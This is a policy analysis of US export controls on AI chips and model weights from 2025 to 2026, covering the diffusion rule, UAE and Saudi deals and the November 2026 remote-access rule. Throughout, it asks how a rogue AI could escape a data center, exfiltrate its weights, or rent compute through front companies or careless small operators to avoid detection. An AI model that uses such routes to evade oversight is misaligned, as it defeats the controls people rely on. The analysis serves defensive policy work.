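Validated end users had to meet security standards by January 15, 2026. The main standard was FedRAMP High, which the US government requires of cloud providers that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access and run a program against insider threats. BIS also wanted a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

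Some of the conditions would also have been useful against a rogue AI. Operators had to log how customers used the machines, keep the weights of controlled models on dedicated devices, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. A one-terabyte model file can be extracted in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second, so this condition would have covered nearly every ordinary network connection.

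National validated end users also had to report their chip inventory and current customers to BIS twice a year. Applicants had to explain how they would prove the chips were still in the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers.

The rule did much less to restrict renting. Validated end users needed permission to train a controlled model outside Tier 1 countries or for a customer based outside them. But BIS expressly left them free to rent out chips for inference (running a finished model), which is all a rogue AI would have needed to keep running.

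### The control on model weights

BIS could not easily measure how dangerous a model was, so it used the computation spent on training as a proxy. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a license to send these models' weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed denial for recipients based outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 could store the weights in a Tier 2 country without a license if the facility met the security standards. OpenAI could therefore have stored a model's weights at a compliant facility in Abu Dhabi, but BIS would probably have refused it a license to transfer them to G42.

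The control also covered weights made abroad. If someone trained a model in Malaysia on chips subject to the EAR, the resulting weights were subject to the EAR too, as were fine-tuned or compressed versions of them.

The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as a threshold that floats upward. Each stronger open release would have exempted some closed models, which is reasonable because there is little point in restricting a model when an equally good one is freely available.

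### The arguments over the rule

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". BIS argued in the published rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that sending chips or advanced models abroad always raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is honest and the country is an ally. It also cited reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. According to Jenner & Block, the rule was also partly a response to growing demand from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which have their own foreign policies.

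The main advantage of a cap is that it doesn't depend on BIS judging each buyer correctly. If BIS approves a dishonest company, the cap still limits how much computing power that company can misuse.

The rule drew broad opposition. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia objected as soon as BIS announced it. In April 2025 seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and would push other countries toward cheap Chinese substitutes. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier complained that the rule downgraded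 dozens of countries to second-tier status.

Regnier had a point, because the rule gave India the same basic allocation as Luxembourg and divided the EU's single market between countries with no cap and countries with a tight cap. The complaint about burden was also fair, at least for operators that needed validation, since the security annex alone ran to 19 paragraphs.

The argument about Chinese substitutes was weaker in 2025 than it sounded, because it assumed that China could supply enough good chips. Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported that users of Huawei's Ascend processors, the main alternative, complained of poor connections between chips, a serious defect in a large cluster. On the day it dropped the diffusion rule, BIS also warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. But the senators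 may prove right in the longer term, because a lasting cap would give both China and the capped countries a reason to develop an alternative.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and publish a replacement. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the old rule in the meantime. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and Nvidia and AMD announced large Saudi chip deals within hours. Capacity reported that the administration would negotiate chip access country by country.

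In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the status of the diffusion rule at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, contrary to many headlines, and that BIS had taken none of the formal steps needed to repeal it. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress before the decision could take effect. Even so, BIS did not start enforcing the diffusion rule. For 18 months, American law required licenses for chips and weights, but officials had orders not to enforce that requirement, and companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

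The first attempt at a replacement failed. The Commerce Department sent a draft to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The draft would again have required American approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* described three levels:

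- For up to 1,000 GB300 chips, exporters would have received fast approval.
- For medium-sized installations, operators would have needed clearance before applying and would have had to admit American inspectors.
- For 200,000 GB300s or more under one organization in one country, governments would have negotiated directly, and the operator would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

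If a GB300 counts the same as a B300, the draft's top level began at the equivalent of about 680,000 H100s, twice what a national validated end user could have owned under the diffusion rule. The draft therefore relied more on inspection and bargaining than on limiting volume. *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an administration official described discussions of the draft as preliminary.

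BIS formally ended the diffusion rule with the rule on remote access it released on November 16, 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the new rule rescinds the regulations that implemented the diffusion rule, which BIS says "has never been enforced". Those regulations included the control on model weights, so it was presumably rescinded too.

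### What the rescission means for a refuge

The caps would not have kept a rogue AI out of a Tier 2 country. The low-volume exception alone would have let any company there buy about 210 eight-H100 servers a year, more than enough to run one copy of a leading model. The caps would have mattered more for a rogue AI running many thousands of copies, because they limited the size of locally owned clusters. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 equal about 119,000 H100s, almost exactly the limit for a national validated end user in early 2026. The caps would therefore have started to restrict G42 and Humain only at the much larger sizes they plan for the coming years.

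The security standards are probably the greater loss. They would have made it harder for a model to get out of a Gulf data center where its developer had lawfully stored it, and investigators could have searched the usage logs they required. But the standards had a large gap, because a company that bought 1,700 H100s under the low-volume exception did not have to keep such logs. A rogue AI looking for a careless host would have done better with a small operator than with G42.

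The weights control would have given Washington a legal claim that did not depend on who the customer was. If a data center in Malaysia had knowingly passed a stolen copy of a controlled model to another company, BIS could have treated the transfer as a violation even if everyone involved was Malaysian and the chips were legal. It could then have threatened to cut off the data center's supply of new chips unless the copy was deleted. BIS could not have fined the AI itself, and the control would have done little against a host who did not know what was running. It would have been useful against people who knew and refused to act.

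## The chip agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

After dropping the diffusion rule, the Trump administration made separate deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both countries started with licenses for a fixed number of chips. In July 2026 the UAE got a list of buyers that may import advanced chips without a license or a quantity limit. Saudi buyers still have to apply for licenses. The governments have published only part of what they agreed, and officials described many of the best-known terms to reporters anonymously.

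### The framework of May 2025

The published agreement, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is only a few paragraphs long. In it, the United States promised to help launch the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus "while meeting robust US security standards". The two governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days. The text does not give a number of chips or describe the security standards.

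During the same visit by President Trump, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE" and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), also from that visit, says the campus's computing power is reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and "approved cloud service providers". The two countries were to improve customer checks together.

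None of these documents mentions the widely reported figure of 500,000 chips a year. It comes from a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025), in which two people familiar with the talks said a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips annually, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would share the rest. For every data center G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. The negotiators had left the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip to a later working group.

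At 300 to 430 chips per megawatt, three years of such imports would fill 3.5 to 5 GW, which is most or all of the Abu Dhabi campus. If G42's own 300,000 chips were all B300s, they would equal about 1 million H100s. That is at the low end of the 1 to 1.5 million that Bloomberg reported in Fortune (2025), and about three times what the diffusion rule would have let a single Emirati company own in 2027.

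Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that the deal could undermine American AI development. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, answered that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily prevent diversion to China. He added that AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase, The National (2025) reported. Sacks had a point about hardware, at least for whole racks of servers, but he didn't address customers who only rent computing power, as a rogue AI probably would.

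### G42's Chinese ties and the first licenses

Much of the distrust concerned G42. The company once used Huawei equipment and owned a stake in ByteDance. It gave up both in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, which relays a Bloomberg report. In April of that year, Microsoft announced an investment that gave it a minority stake in G42 and a seat on the board.

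The money came with an unusual contract, which the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement and describes as binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. American lawmakers and security officials helped shape it. The embassy's summary does not give the terms.

Emirati business with China continued after G42 broke with Huawei. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China. Mubadala is also a G42 shareholder. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, defended the UAE before a House committee in February 2026. He said that the Emirati government had worked to address Washington's concerns whenever it raised them about particular transactions with China, and that the same worries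 apply to most American partners, including Canada (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

BIS issued the first export licenses in October 2025, five months after the framework. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, to use in the UAE (Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025)). An American official said in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025) that BIS issued them only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. This test differs somewhat from the one in the White House summary, which compares the size and power of data centers, because a dollar-for-dollar match need not produce equal computing power.

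G42 got nothing in that round (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). Some American officials still thought that the May agreement's security conditions weren't detailed enough and that the United States had received too little in return for 500,000 chips a year (The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025)).

G42 got its approval in November, when the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain. A Reuters report on KFGO valued 35,000 of these chips at about $1 billion. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not give their details. BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" when the department announced the approvals, so they probably settled some of the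 details afterwards.

The 35,000 chips for G42 were about a third of its yearly share in the reported draft. If Washington had kept using licenses, it could have decided on each further batch after seeing how G42 handled the last one.

### The July 2026 rule

Eight months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped requiring licenses for G42. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS gave two main reasons for upgrading the country: its status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. After the war began, its officials lobbied the White House directly for the upgrade, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal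 article carried by Hindustan Times.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in the same article that help against Iran doesn't show that the UAE can keep a data center secure, which seems right. BIS offers a partial answer in the rule itself, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It cites its export control officer in the country, who works with Emirati authorities against smuggling networks, and praises the UAE's own trade controls. But those measures mostly concern goods that cross borders, not the security of data centers.

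Moving a country into Group A:5 normally opens License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which allows exports of many sensitive goods without individual licenses. In the UAE, BIS limited STA to the approved entities on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. The same list determines who may receive advanced AI chips without a license. It has three parts:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces, may receive chips and use STA. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify.
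- **G42 and Core42** may receive chips but may not use STA. Their status expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- **Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI**, with their subsidiaries, may receive chips and use STA. They have no expiry date.

STA is useful to the American companies because it also covers some of the other equipment a data center needs, such as thermal cameras for guarding the site.

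MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, is not on the list. BIS wrote only that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the fund. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that this sentence appears in the introduction to the rule, not in the regulation, so MGX still needs a license each time. BIS now presumes approval for the UAE in general, so favorable review may no longer give MGX much of an advantage.

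Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS reviews requests case by case, considering American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record.

The rule sets no maximum number of chips for approved entities. It also doesn't require them to provide usage logs, customer inventories or outside security audits, all of which the diffusion rule would have required from a company of G42's size. The published rule does not extend the conditions of the November 2025 approval to the chips G42 buys without a license, though an unpublished agreement may. Morgan Lewis expects the safeguards that Emirati companies have already built to shape what Washington requires of others. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some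 of the commentary on the rule inaccurate and argued that the upgrade would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The upgrade may do so in practice, but the public cannot confirm this from the rule's text.

### Four buyers in Abu Dhabi

Suppose Core42, Microsoft, a ministry and a local cloud company each order 1,000 GB300 chips for their own data centers in Abu Dhabi, with delivery in January 2027. The local company is not on BIS's list.

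| Buyer | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | No | The list covers all UAE government agencies |
| Core42 | No | The list names it, but the same order after April 6, 2027 would need a license unless BIS renews its status |
| Microsoft | No | The list names it and covers its subsidiaries, with no expiry date |
| Local cloud company | Yes | The general license requirement for the UAE still applies |

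Egan, Leiter and colleagues stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the final recipient and every end user must be on the list, not just the buyer. The supplier therefore needs a license if the ministry has a private contractor receive and run the servers, or if Core42 buys servers and hands them over to the local company.

The list covers all subsidiaries of the eight American companies, but for G42 it names only G42 Cloud Technology and, separately, Core42. It does not include Khazna, the group's data-center company. Khazna can presumably house servers that belong to Core42, but it seems to need a license to receive chips of its own.

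The local company could also rent chips. If BIS's older advice on rented computing applies, a customer who logs in to Core42's machines is not an end user of the chips. The July rule doesn't address this. Core42 could therefore probably rent 1,000 chips to a company that would have needed a license to buy them. The November 2026 rule would not stop the rental if the company had Emirati owners, even if a rogue AI was using it as a front. The list of approved entities is therefore a very weak control on who uses the chips, although it is fairly strong on who holds them.

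### What "become U.S. companies" means

Under a clause in the rule's introduction, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. BIS does not explain what would count as becoming a U.S. company.

To satisfy the clause, G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. It might also be able to put only the sensitive parts of its business under American control, with a separate board. Export control specialists quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such language and didn't know how seriously to take it. The law firm Morrison Foerster takes the clause to mean companies with headquarters in the United States (*U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*). But BIS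 used the term "U.S.-headquartered" for the eight American companies in the same rule and chose different words for G42. BIS may have meant something different, or it may have drafted the clause carelessly.

The clause also doesn't quite match the regulation that follows it. The introduction implies that G42 could keep its status by becoming American. The binding note under the list has no such exception, and the authorization expires on April 6 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Read literally, this means even a fully American G42 would lose its status if BIS issued no notice. BIS was exempt from the usual duty to invite public comments before issuing the rule, so outsiders had no formal chance to ask about this beforehand.

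G42 seems to have taken the clause seriously. By July 2026 Emirati officials had indicated that it planned to become an American company with mostly American owners, according to the Journal's report in Hindustan Times. In September Bloomberg reported talks about selling a majority stake. In November, however, G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all requirements. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the company. She thinks the ambiguity will last as long as Washington sees a commercial interest "without evidence of risk".

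EnterpriseAM suggests three things Washington may have wanted: a way out if chips or technology reached China, leverage in later talks, or an American stake in G42 like the one the government took in Intel. Washington could have wanted all three, and a deadline nine months away serves each of them.

The UAE has reasons to resist American ownership. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which lets a foreign government run its systems on G42's machines while keeping legal control over them. American investigators with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would therefore "fatally compromise" the sales pitch. The UAE also has some leverage, because its funds invest heavily in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

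If G42 were American, the FBI could get a warrant for the records of an account in Abu Dhabi without first asking the Emirati government. That access would hurt G42's sales, but it would help an investigator looking for a rogue AI. The FBI would still need some reason to suspect the account.

### The Emirati stake in the Trump family's business

Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, is also a business partner of President Trump's family. He and other investors agreed, four days before Trump's second inauguration, to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. In financial disclosures released in June 2026, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale, according to Hindustan Times. Separately, MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token tied to the dollar, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange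 Binance (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)).

Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule and its security risks. At a House hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it smelled like "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said at the hearing that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's relatives or World Liberty executives, and he called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, attributed the upgrade to decades of dependable cooperation. EnterpriseAM reported that Democratic lawmakers told voters before the November 2026 midterm elections that they would investigate if they won control of Congress.

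The payments are documented, but these reports contain no evidence that the money bought the rule. The war is a plausible alternative explanation, and the UAE had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration. Even so, a president whose family does business with G42's chairman has a reason to be lenient if G42 turns out to have checked its customers badly. Outsiders can't easily rule out such leniency while the security terms are secret.

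### Saudi Arabia's case-by-case approvals

Saudi Arabia has no list of approved entities, so BIS decides on each application separately. Humain received approval on the same published terms as G42, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the United States since 2018. The UAE now has a standing status in the regulations, while Saudi Arabia has a license that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user and that "may be ephemeral", Park told EnterpriseAM.

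Park gives several possible reasons. Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally, a more common status than Major Defense Partner, which only the UAE and India hold. BIS has an officer working with the authorities in the UAE, and Park doesn't know whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. Timing may also have mattered, since the Saudi memorandum on AI came six months after the Emirati framework. Ties to China explain less, because both countries have them. In Saudi Arabia, for example, Huawei's cloud service has operated since September 2023.

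The license requirement depends on the destination, so it applies to American companies in Saudi Arabia too. Amazon can bring any number of chips to its own data centers in Abu Dhabi without a license, but it would need one from BIS to install the 150,000 chips it has agreed to manage for Humain in Riyadh.

After the November approval, Humain had approval for less than a tenth of the chips it expected to need, and every further batch requires another decision. Amit Jain, the head of Luma AI, was therefore too optimistic when he told Semafor after the approval that "the biggest uncertainty that was there is gone".

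Washington can still approve large numbers of chips through case-by-case review. On November 23, 2026, it approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for data centers owned by American companies and the rest for the state-owned company QAI (Wilkins, in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*). QAI's share alone is almost three times the number approved for Humain. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington extends the same treatment to other Gulf states, but the Qatari approval suggests that the administration is still willing to use licenses for very large orders.

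The Saudi arrangement has one advantage over the Emirati one for finding a rogue AI. Each new application gives BIS a chance to ask who has been using the last batch of chips, though it is unknown whether BIS does so.

### Which conditions could expose a hidden AI

The known conditions fall into five groups. Some are in published rules, while others are known from official summaries or from anonymous sources in the press.

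| What it governs | Condition | How the public knows of it | Would it reveal an AI behind a customer account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | American companies own and operate most advanced chips in the UAE | Officials' statements; the 80 percent share only from the press | No, but American staff would run the machines |
| Ownership | G42 and Core42 become US companies or reapply | Published rule, term undefined | No, but US warrants would reach their records |
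| Investment | The UAE matches its data centers with American ones | Official summary; dollar-for-dollar matching only from the press | No |
| Physical security | Sites meet "robust" or "rigorous" standards | Official statements, without the standards | No |
| Customers | Campus capacity goes to US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, with stricter customer checks | Official statement, without the procedures | Only if the checks reach the providers' own customers |
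| Customers | Every end user of license-free chips is on BIS's list | Published rule | No, because people who rent probably don't count |
| Reporting | G42 and Humain report to BIS under the 2025 approvals | Official statement, without the contents | Unknown |
| Reporting | G42 tracks workloads and verifies users | Public description of a voluntary pilot | Possibly |

The investment terms serve American economic policy and don't affect who uses a chip. Physical security is more relevant, because guards and locked rooms make it harder to steal hardware or a model's weights. The UAE describes its protections as a "Regulated Technology Environment" with extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols (UAE Preferred, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). But physical security doesn't stop a program that gets in through a paid account.

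The customer checks on the campus may not reach a rogue AI, because the campus sells its capacity wholesale to a handful of large cloud companies, which are easy to identify. A rogue AI would be a customer of one of those companies, perhaps through a small front company. Whether anyone looked closely at the front company would depend mainly on the cloud company's ordinary sign-up procedure, unless the unpublished protocols require more.

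G42's tracking system is the one serious exception. In February 2026 the company announced plans to develop an "assurance framework" for its American chips. The UAE Embassy says G42 is now piloting a "Common Operating Picture" that gives American partners a live view of the chips. It uses cryptography to track every workload and every token (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), and it automatically checks that only authorized users have access. Helberg told Congress that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters.

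If the system works as described, it would be quite good at exposing an AI that had broken in, because the AI's workload would match no authorized user and ought to stand out. An AI that rented through a front company would be harder to catch, because the system checks for users that American or Emirati law excludes. If investigators later found a lead, such as a bank account or a stolen password, they could still use the system's records to look up which machines the customer had used and when.

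The only detailed descriptions of the system come from the Emirati government and from an American official who was defending the relationship, and neither includes test results. The system is voluntary and, in Helberg's account, covers the clusters that G42 owns and uses. The eight American companies, which were supposed to receive four-fifths of the UAE's chips, are outside it, and so is Humain. BIS could make the system a condition of renewing G42's status in April 2027, but has announced no plan to do so.

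## The November 2026 rule on rented computing and on Southeast Asia

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, closed much of the gap between the controls on buying chips and those on renting them. The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center outside the United States that rents a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another restricted country. It also requires a license for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Other parts tighten the controls on chip factories and rescind the diffusion rule.

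BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, which applies while the public can still comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI". BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Chip exports were already under heightened scrutiny because of an alleged Chinese espionage affair involving Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

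### How the data-center control works

The worldwide control is section 744.24 of the EAR. It applies to the chips, so the supplier is the first company that has to consider it. Suppose an American firm wants to ship Nvidia servers to a data center in Norway, a close partner to which it could normally ship them without a license.

The control covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, even if foreign-made, and related software and technology. The EAR usually disregard a small share of American content in a foreign product, but a supplier who knows of a restricted use can't rely on that exception here.

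The supplier then has to consider the Norwegian operator's customers. A customer is restricted if its headquarters, or that of its ultimate parent, is in Macau or a D:5 country, so an Irish subsidiary of a Chinese group is restricted. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 D:5 countries, including Cambodia and Venezuela. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China.

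A license is required when restricted companies have access to more than 12 million TPP, counted across all the chips they can use. BIS counts several sites as one if they share resources and workloads over a network "as a unified whole". It is less clear whether the limit applies to each restricted company or to all of them together. Katten treats the limit as applying to each company or corporate group, while WilmerHale describes a total for all of them. BIS uses both the singular and the plural in its explanation of the rule, so it would help if the final version settled this.

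The control also covers indirect service, because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. If a Norwegian software firm rents the chips to train a model for a company in Shanghai, the supplier has to treat that as service to the Shanghai company. Holland & Knight point out that the control also covers a customer "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Read broadly, that could include any AI developer with a large Chinese client.

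All of this depends on what the supplier knows when it ships. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by waiting for certainty.

If the conditions are met, the supplier must apply for a license, and BIS reviews the application case by case. No license exceptions are available. The text refers to chips "destined to" a data center that serves restricted companies above the threshold, so on a literal reading the supplier needs a license even for chips meant for the data center's Norwegian customers. An operator could lose its license-free supply for the whole site by serving one Chinese customer, so many will probably turn such customers away.

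BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The computing power must serve only that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

### The threshold in chips and megawatts

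BIS did not translate 12 million TPP into hardware. National Law Review made the conversion from manufacturers' performance claims:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The B300 figure corresponds to 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, multiplied by four. The 223 B300s need only about half a megawatt. Four full GB300 racks would need less than 1 megawatt even if each drew 240 kilowatts, the maximum that ITPro's *Engineering the Exascale AI Factory* gives for a rack of the newer Vera Rubin chips.

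The threshold is about 0.05 percent of the capacity of a 1 GW campus filled entirely with B300s. BIS used a much higher threshold in May 2025, when its guidance told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 MW.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that it is less than half of the diffusion rule's yearly low-volume exception. Whether it is too low depends on what BIS wants to prevent. The rule's summary emphasizes training advanced models, and 12 million TPP is very little for that. Running at full theoretical speed, 758 H100s would take over four years to do 10^26 operations, the level at which the diffusion rule's control on model weights began, and real training runs are slower. But BIS also says it wants to restrict computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. A cluster of that size can serve a finished model to many users at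 once or adapt an existing model to a new task, so the threshold makes more sense as a limit on those uses.

Even 223 B300s would fill 28 servers of eight chips each, far more than the few that one copy of a model needs.

### What the data center has to find out

BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about the data center's customer checks and to be able to produce it later. The operator's promise that it has no Chinese customers isn't enough alone. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included indirect control so that companies couldn't escape the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

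This goes further than the test for who counts as a restricted company. If a Chinese investor owns a fifth of a Singaporean startup, the check should reveal that stake, but the startup's headquarters and ultimate parent may still be in Singapore. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may want suppliers to consider control as well as ownership when they decide who the ultimate parent is. Suppliers would then have to rely heavily on their own judgment about startups they may never have dealt with.

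If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier must then either clear up the doubt before shipping or apply for a license. This presumption is probably the strongest part of the control, since an operator that keeps poor records may have trouble buying more chips even if all its customers are legitimate.

After delivery, the operator needs a license if it starts to provide a restricted company with computing power above the threshold. BIS treats this change as a transfer within the country, even though no chip has moved. The requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original import, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers that ship without a license must tell the recipient about the requirement.

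A license therefore depends on who owns the customer, or the company the customer works for, and on how much computing power is involved. BIS does not require the data center to find out whether a person or a program directs the work. The purpose of the computing does matter when a customer claims the recommender exception or trains models for somebody else, but even then BIS wants to know which company benefits.

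The rule does not cover companies with owners in unrestricted countries, restricted companies that rent little computing power, or anyone who rents from a data center in the United States. The first group is the largest, and BIS says it wants to promote legitimate use of American technology abroad. A rogue AI that rented computing power could appear in the operator's records as any of these customers. It might also cause some of the harms BIS lists as reasons for the rule, such as cyberattacks and the theft of algorithms, but the rule addresses those harms only when a company from a restricted country gets the computing power.

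The checks might still reveal a rogue AI by accident. An operator that has to establish who owns its customers may notice one whose owners it can't identify. Katten warns that an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the license requirement, and it advises operators to obtain statements from customers about how they will use the chips. It also recommends contracts that let the operator audit a customer and suspend or end the service. BIS doesn't require these terms, but they would be useful against a rogue AI because the operator could investigate an odd account and cut it off without first proving an export violation.

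BIS can also notify a company that it needs a license for particular shipments. According to National Law Review (2026), BIS can do this when there is an unacceptable risk that the chips will end up in the restricted data-center use. BIS would therefore have trouble using this power against an operator if the only concern was a rogue AI with no link to a restricted country. Even if BIS did issue a notice, it would stop new chips from arriving but leave the installed ones running.

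### Services that already exist

Data centers that provided restricted companies with a "significant" amount of computing power before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. After that they "face future export restrictions", which presumably means BIS could block their supply of new chips. BIS hasn't defined "significant" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the 12 million TPP threshold to apply.

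According to the Legal 500, BIS also hasn't explained what happens to a data center that applies in time but has no license when the 90 days end. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a license would exempt the operator from.

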